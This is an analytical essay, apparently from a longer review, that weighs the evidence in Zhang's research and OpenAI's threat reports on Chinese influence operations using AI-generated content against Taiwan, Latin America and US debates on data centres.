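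Zhang's explanation for the minimal impact fits the DNA test, which fact-checkers examined and rejected. It is less convincing for the "Secret History" videos on YouTube. If hardly any real users engaged with them, fact-checkers had few false beliefs to correct, although Wang's early warning may have sped up the videos' removal.

In the same article, Zhang wrote that the Party was now "comfortably leveraging AI-generated content as a cornerstone" of its influence operations and propaganda. This claim is about the Party's methods, so it is compatible with a minimal effect on voters, but it goes further than his evidence. AI was central to the videos, which were one part of one of his two operations. The rest consisted of text posts, doctored pictures, purported leaks and a forgery that needed no AI. The foundation's summary of Wang's study describes AI content as playing a minority role in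 the campaign, which seems more accurate.

### Zhang's proposals for AI companies

Zhang wanted companies such as Synthesia and D-ID to check their customers much more carefully. If they did not, he thought governments should consider making generative AI companies liable for defamation or for facilitating electoral interference.

It is reasonable to ask a business that sells subscriptions to check its customers, though a check at sign-up would miss an operator who used a stolen identity or bought access through someone else. Checking scripts might catch more, because a company has to process text to turn it into speech, and repeated scripts about one obscure document should stand out.

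Liability would give companies a financial reason to do this work, but the case against it is good. By Zhang's account, D-ID did not knowingly help anyone, so a court would be punishing it for a customer's lie. A claimant would also have to show which product made a given video, and Zhang managed this for only two. Operators could switch to Chinese products, whose makers are hard to sue from abroad. Western companies might protect themselves by refusing all political scripts, including satire and ordinary campaigning.

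Li describes a related problem in Taiwan, where the law punishes people who intentionally spread false information to affect an election. Investigators can rarely find those people, let alone prove what they intended. The software company is easier to find, which makes it a tempting defendant but no more responsible. A penalty for companies that ignored specific warnings about a customer would be easier to defend.

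Zhang also asked Western governments and companies to reconsider their investments in Chinese AI. He argued that any Chinese AI company likely to make a good return would also have capabilities that the Party wants for its military or intelligence services, and that China's National Intelligence Law would require it to cooperate. His argument depends far more on that law than on his evidence against Mobvoi, which consisted of one video and one group of police customers.

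Zhang asked less of OpenAI, which had just announced measures to protect elections. He wanted it to publish reports on the people and governments misusing its products, as social-media platforms already did. OpenAI went on to publish such reports, and Zhang later worked on them.

### Chinese makers of persuasive tools

Mobvoi appears again in *Persuasive Technologies in China* (Zhang, Ryan and colleagues, 2024), which ASPI published in November 2024. The report examines digital systems that shape people's attitudes and behaviour by exploiting their physiological and cognitive reactions, a definition that covers generative AI, wearable devices and brain–computer interfaces. Zhang was one of five authors, and ASPI's newsletter lists Daria Impiombato first. The US State Department's Global Engagement Center paid for the report, as it had for "Gaming public opinion".

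The authors found that Mobvoi and two other Chinese companies, Silicon Intelligence and OneSight, had used their technology to support the Party. This support included open propaganda, disinformation aimed at foreign audiences and joint projects with the military, but the authors do not specify in their key findings which company did what. A fourth company, Midu, supplies generative AI tools that government and Party offices use to manage public opinion inside China. The authors say only that these tools could be used for foreign interference.

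*It's not too late to regulate persuasive technologies* (2024), an article in The Strategist that accompanied the report, acknowledges that most of the case studies concern domestic uses. These are good evidence that Chinese AI companies work closely with the state at home, but they add little to what the "Secret History" videos had already shown about the use of such tools against voters abroad.

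### AI in operations against Taiwan since 2024

More recent evidence shows AI use in parts of the work that viewers never see. *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, September 2026) describes a post on a Chinese content farm that still contained a line from an AI prompt. The line was an instruction to rewrite an article in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan, for a Taiwanese audience in no more than 500 words. Someone deleted it within two minutes, but Wang's research team found it in the editing history. A leftover prompt is much stronger evidence of AI use than text that reads as if a machine wrote it.

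Private companies may be doing some of this work. *China Weaponising AI* (Ziyauddin, 2025) relays a Taipei Times story about internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company believed to have close links to the state. A Vanderbilt University institute obtained the documents, which point to a coordinated strategy for manipulating political debate in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Such documents can show what a company planned or hoped to sell, but they are weak evidence of how many people it reached.

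Some operations still use their old methods. Jao also describes a March 2026 Meta report on a China-based network that the company had disrupted. The network spent $15,000 on advertising and used internet addresses in Taiwan to look local, and people seem to have coordinated it by hand.

Some of the newer videos drew responses from real people, though not always the intended ones. In January 2026, AI videos showed girls supposedly from a well-known Taipei high school calling for unification with China in realistic Taiwanese accents. The school admits only boys, and OECD's *China Uses AI-Generated Deepfake Videos for Political Propaganda Targeting Taiwan* (2026) records that the videos drew ridicule. Mocking comments are authentic engagement, but they are little evidence that the videos persuaded anyone.

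The KMT has also become a target. During its 2025 leadership election, a fake video showed the candidate Hau Lung-pin kissing a city councillor. According to ChinaTalk's *AI Slopaganda in the KMT Election*, Hau blamed overseas accounts and cited a National Security Bureau count of more than 1,000 videos about the race, which is again a measure of output. KMT politicians had previously disputed claims of Chinese interference, but some were now making such claims themselves.

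AI video about Taiwanese politics does not always come from Beijing. Li's *Artificial Applause* describes a wave of YouTube videos in which AI-generated characters praise Taiwan and report invented events. The reasons for these videos remain unclear. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Analysis of Chinese-language False Information Trends* reports that other AI channels earn money by giving elderly viewers inaccurate health advice.

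*Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, identifies efficiency, more than realistic fakes, as the main risk. AI lets operators work in more languages and formats, and makes their output harder to detect. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026) warns that autonomous AI agents could in theory keep a campaign running continuously, whereas human operators concentrate on elections. It also reports that funding cuts in 2025 have weakened the civil-society groups that countered the 2024 operations. The Asia Fact Check Lab, the Radio Free Asia unit that had examined the forged DNA test, was among those hit by the cuts.

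## ChatGPT-written personas and posts: Zhang's investigations at OpenAI

OpenAI began publishing threat reports, which describe users it has banned for misusing its models, in February 2024, a month after Zhang had called on it to do so. By February 2025 he was working there. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) lists him as one of four authors, with Matthew Richard, Nathaniel Hartley and Ben Nimmo, a principal investigator at the company. Zhang is also one of five authors of the June 2025 report and one of seven of the October 2025 report. None of these reports identifies who wrote which case, so the findings can only be attributed to the whole team.

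The February and June 2026 reports don't list authors. Zhang and Nimmo discussed the June findings at an OpenAI event that month, but this doesn't show that Zhang wrote either report.

### What an AI company can see

At ASPI, Zhang had to start from what fake accounts posted, but at OpenAI he can also see prompts, the instructions users type into ChatGPT. Someone who poses online as an American may write prompts in Chinese during Beijing office hours. This mismatch matters because the request is often harmless, and a real voter might ask for help with the same tweet.

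Some operators also reveal how they work. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes "Sneer Review", a likely Chinese operation whose members used ChatGPT to write what looked like an internal performance review. An outside researcher would have needed a leak to get such a document. The review described the platforms they targeted and how they maintained their accounts, and the accounts OpenAI found online behaved in much the same way.

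Prompts can also expose fake engagement. The same operators generated 220 comments about a TikTok video that falsely accused Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist, of appearing in a pornographic film. The video displayed 199 comments. OpenAI could tell that the operators had probably written most of them, whereas an outsider might have thought they came from shocked viewers.

OpenAI sees much less once a text leaves ChatGPT. Its investigators search the public internet for matching posts, much as Zhang did at ASPI, and rely on the platforms' public counts of views and likes. If an operator switches to another company's model, the investigators may no longer be able to track them.

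OpenAI can misjudge what it finds. In 2024 it gave a Russian operation called "Stop News" a fairly high impact rating, largely because British websites seemed to have partnered with it. The French government agency VIGINUM and other researchers then showed that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add their content without the websites' knowledge. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) lowered the rating.

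### The Breakout Scale

Those ratings come from Nimmo's Breakout Scale, which has six categories. A Category 1 operation is active on one platform and shows no sign of spreading beyond its own accounts. A Category 2 operation is active on several platforms but still has little or no real audience. In Category 3, the operation has reached several communities on several platforms, and in Category 4, mainstream media have carried its content. In Category 5, celebrities amplify the content. In Category 6, the content leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence.

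The scale records where content has travelled. It does not count readers, and a high category does not mean that anyone changed their mind.

| Chinese operation | Report | Zhang's role | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored Discontent | February 2025 | One of four authors | 4 |
| Sneer Review | June 2025 | One of five authors | Low 3, if the engagement was real |
| Uncle Spam | June 2025 | One of five authors | 2 |
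| Nine—emdash Line | October 2025 | One of seven authors | 2 |
| Cyber special operations | February 2026 | No authors listed | Not rated |
| Data Center Bandwagon | June 2026 | No authors listed; Zhang discussed it publicly | No separate rating |
| Tech and Tariffs | June 2026 | No authors listed; Zhang discussed it publicly | 1 |

### Articles in Latin American newspapers

The operators behind "Sponsored Discontent" used ChatGPT for two purposes, with very different results. One was to attack Cai Xia, a dissident who once taught at the Chinese Communist Party's Central Party School. They typically asked ChatGPT to write replies to her tweets or videos, which accounts posing as Americans or Indians posted on X. The accounts had few followers and drew little engagement. OpenAI says it might have attributed the operation to Spamouflage if it had seen only this activity.

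The operators also used ChatGPT to write newspaper articles, asking it to translate Chinese-language articles into Spanish and expand them. The articles portrayed the United States as a failing society, with stories about homelessness, fentanyl and political violence. News websites often published them on the same day, especially in the weeks before the 2024 APEC forum in Peru. Of the 19 headlines in the report, 14 appeared on Peruvian sites and the rest on sites in Mexico, Ecuador and Spain. OpenAI had not previously seen a Chinese operation place long articles in mainstream Latin American media.

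At least some of the articles were probably advertising. One was labelled "patrocinado", Spanish for "sponsored", and the operators had asked ChatGPT to translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organisation. Almost all the websites credited the same person, and some linked that person to a Chinese company, Jilin Yousen Culture Communication.

The Category 4 rating is based on the wide readership of these websites, but OpenAI could not measure how many people read the articles. A sponsored article on a popular site may have hardly any readers. Selling space for a story is also different from choosing to pick it up. If the operators paid for most of the articles, the rating mainly shows that they had a budget. ChatGPT quickly gave them fluent Spanish, but a translator could have done the same, and the articles still needed *La República*'s agreement to appear there.

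### Invented veterans and arguments between fake accounts

AI did more to shape the personas in "Uncle Spam", which OpenAI investigated after a tip from Meta. The operators invented American veterans who criticised the US administration, and used ChatGPT to make logos for their profile pictures. Unlike generated portraits, logos have no artificial face for readers to notice. One account on Bluesky, a social network similar to X, had a logo reading "Veterans for Justice".

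The same network argued both for and against US tariffs. It also asked ChatGPT when to post for the most engagement. In 2022 Meta noticed that these operators posted during the Chinese working day, the same kind of clue Zhang used at ASPI. Operators who follow advice on timing will be harder to identify by their posting hours. The new personas still attracted little interest, and most of their posts on X received few or no likes. Some accounts had thousands of followers, but OpenAI could not tell whether these were real.

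"Nine—emdash Line" takes its name from the nine-dash line, China's disputed claim to most of the South China Sea, and from the long dashes in its AI-written posts. The posts accused Vietnam of environmental damage, attacked the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, and insulted Hong Kong's democracy activists. In one case an operator generated an attack on the activists and then a reply defending them, and two fake accounts posted the exchange. OpenAI found that often the only replies or reposts came from the network's own accounts. Better writing had not made the personas convincing, because the accounts were easy to identify from their stock photographs and recycled hashtags.

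### "Cyber special operations"

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes an account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, this user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

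OpenAI found posts that matched the report, but hardly anyone had seen them. None of the YouTube videos it found had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, had 108. According to the user's own figures for a wider set of operations, one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. These figures are fairly believable because someone reporting to superiors has little reason to understate success.

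The same user described harassment that may have done more damage. Operators had spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of Jie Lijian, a dissident who was still alive. They also claimed to have filed thousands of false complaints against another critic, Hui Bo, and to have created dozens of imitations of his X account. OpenAI found that X had restricted Hui's account and that impostors appeared above it in search results, but could not confirm that the complaints caused the restriction. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that people who judge Chinese operations by likes and retweets are "missing the point". While at ASPI, Zhang had made the same argument about harassment, but it is weak when applied to the campaign against Takaichi, which needed Japanese readers to succeed.

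ChatGPT was a small part of this work. The user said that teams in one province had experimented with running Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own computers. OpenAI cannot see what operators do with those models, so its reports cannot show how much the Chinese security services use AI overall.

### Fake Americans on data centres and tariffs

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts. In the first, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", the operators posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. They asked ChatGPT for comic strips based on a real regional newspaper's reporting about power prices, then posted them on X with links to genuine news stories. OpenAI thought the operators worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial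 government clients.

The operators also used ChatGPT to edit their work reports. One set out a plan for Facebook that included believable everyday personas, backup accounts and paid advertising. The plan was more ambitious than the posts OpenAI found. Elsewhere in the operation, personas posing as Chinese immigrants, students and mothers in the United States were to send messages encouraging a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer living there, to talk about America's failings. Persuading a real person with an existing audience to do this could have worked much better than posting from new accounts, but OpenAI does not report that anyone responded.

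The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons that attacked US trade and technology policy. Its operators told ChatGPT to show President Trump but leave out Xi Jinping. OpenAI connected them to X accounts that falsely claimed hackers had stolen their ChatGPT data, and compared these claims to the earlier campaign against Lynas. The evidence for the connection is reposts, and accounts from both sets quoting the same tweet within a few hours. None of the accounts complaining about stolen data appeared to have posted text written by ChatGPT.

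The Category 1 rating appears in the discussion of "Tech and Tariffs", which posted on X. It fits the data-centre campaign less well because Nimmo said that campaign had used both X and Facebook, but OpenAI found little authentic engagement with either. Zhang described data-centre posts with only three views. "I suspect that one view was myself, another view was Ben," he said at the OpenAI event, and the third was probably the operator checking that the post had gone up.

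### Followers, bans and the effect of AI

Nimmo used a Russian operation to explain why some AI-written posts get many more views than others. Its operator had asked ChatGPT for a batch of tweets in a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X. One had 155,000 views and another had 57. Nimmo attributed the difference to audience size, saying the first account had 800,000 followers and the second had 800. The written report puts the counts at over 600,000 and 827 as of January 2026.

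The example is persuasive because the same model wrote both tweets from the same instructions, but it compares only the best and worst results in a small batch. On the written figures, the larger account had over 700 times as many followers but more than 2,600 times as many views, so follower numbers don't explain the whole gap. OpenAI's conclusion that AI-generated content was not the decisive factor is probably right, though the company has an interest in it because it sells the model that generated the content.

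The reports offer rougher evidence about what AI changes in an operation. Nimmo recalled a Chinese network from 2018 and 2019 whose supposedly American accounts used a laboured metaphor about the water of democracy and the boat of presidential rule. The newer networks write much better English, yet most still have almost no audience. The comparison is loose because the operators and platforms differ, but it suggests that bad English was not the main thing limiting the older accounts' reach.

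Losing access to OpenAI's models affected two operations differently. In a 2024 case, one operator was using OpenAI's software to write replies for what looked like hundreds of social media accounts. Nimmo said the ban took the whole operation offline for about ten weeks. Part of the "Nine—emdash Line" network kept posting after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts, and the Philippine news site Philstar.com found it independently. AI was evidently essential to the first operation's output but replaceable in the second. We can't tell from either case whether AI won the operation more readers.

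### OpenAI's interest in the findings

OpenAI had a stake in the June 2026 report because it needs data centres and one of the two campaigns had attacked the company. The timing also suited the industry. Five days before publication, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported that pro-AI groups were already blaming China-linked accounts for opposition to data centres. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* called the report "a convenient narrative" for developers facing local resistance.

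At the event, Zhang described the American debates as legitimate and said that people had been raising these concerns long before the operation, which he thought began in early 2026. The host, Chris Nicholson of OpenAI's Global Affairs staff, was less careful. He wondered why "grandmas in Pensacola" cared about data centres in Texas, as if interest in a distant data centre were suspicious in itself.

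Outside researchers gave little support to the idea of a large Chinese campaign. In WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR story, Darren Linvill of Clemson University said of his own search, "We haven't found much." He thought Chinese accounts focused more on China's image than on American local politics. The story also cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities, and notes that many of the wealthy people blaming China had money in AI.

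According to Slashdot's *Is China Secretly Fueling America's Data Center Rage?*, which relays an Axios report, X later identified about 200 accounts posting on AI and energy among 200,000 suspected Chinese ones. This makes it more likely that OpenAI had found something real, but 200 accounts are only 0.1% of the total. X is also not a neutral source, since its owner, Elon Musk, builds AI data centres.

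OpenAI's finding that the campaigns failed is easier to trust than its account of their importance, because the company had more to gain from finding a successful Chinese campaign. Zhang argued that the case still mattered as a sign of Beijing's intentions. He said the Party works through directives from the top, so other parts of the system were likely to run similar operations. That is possible, but a contractor working for provincial clients is weak evidence of an order from Beijing.

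OpenAI could have made its account easier to check by naming the contractor, as it named Jilin Yousen in 2025. It evidently knew the name, because Zhang said he had given it to Codex, OpenAI's AI agent, and asked for a background report on the contractor.
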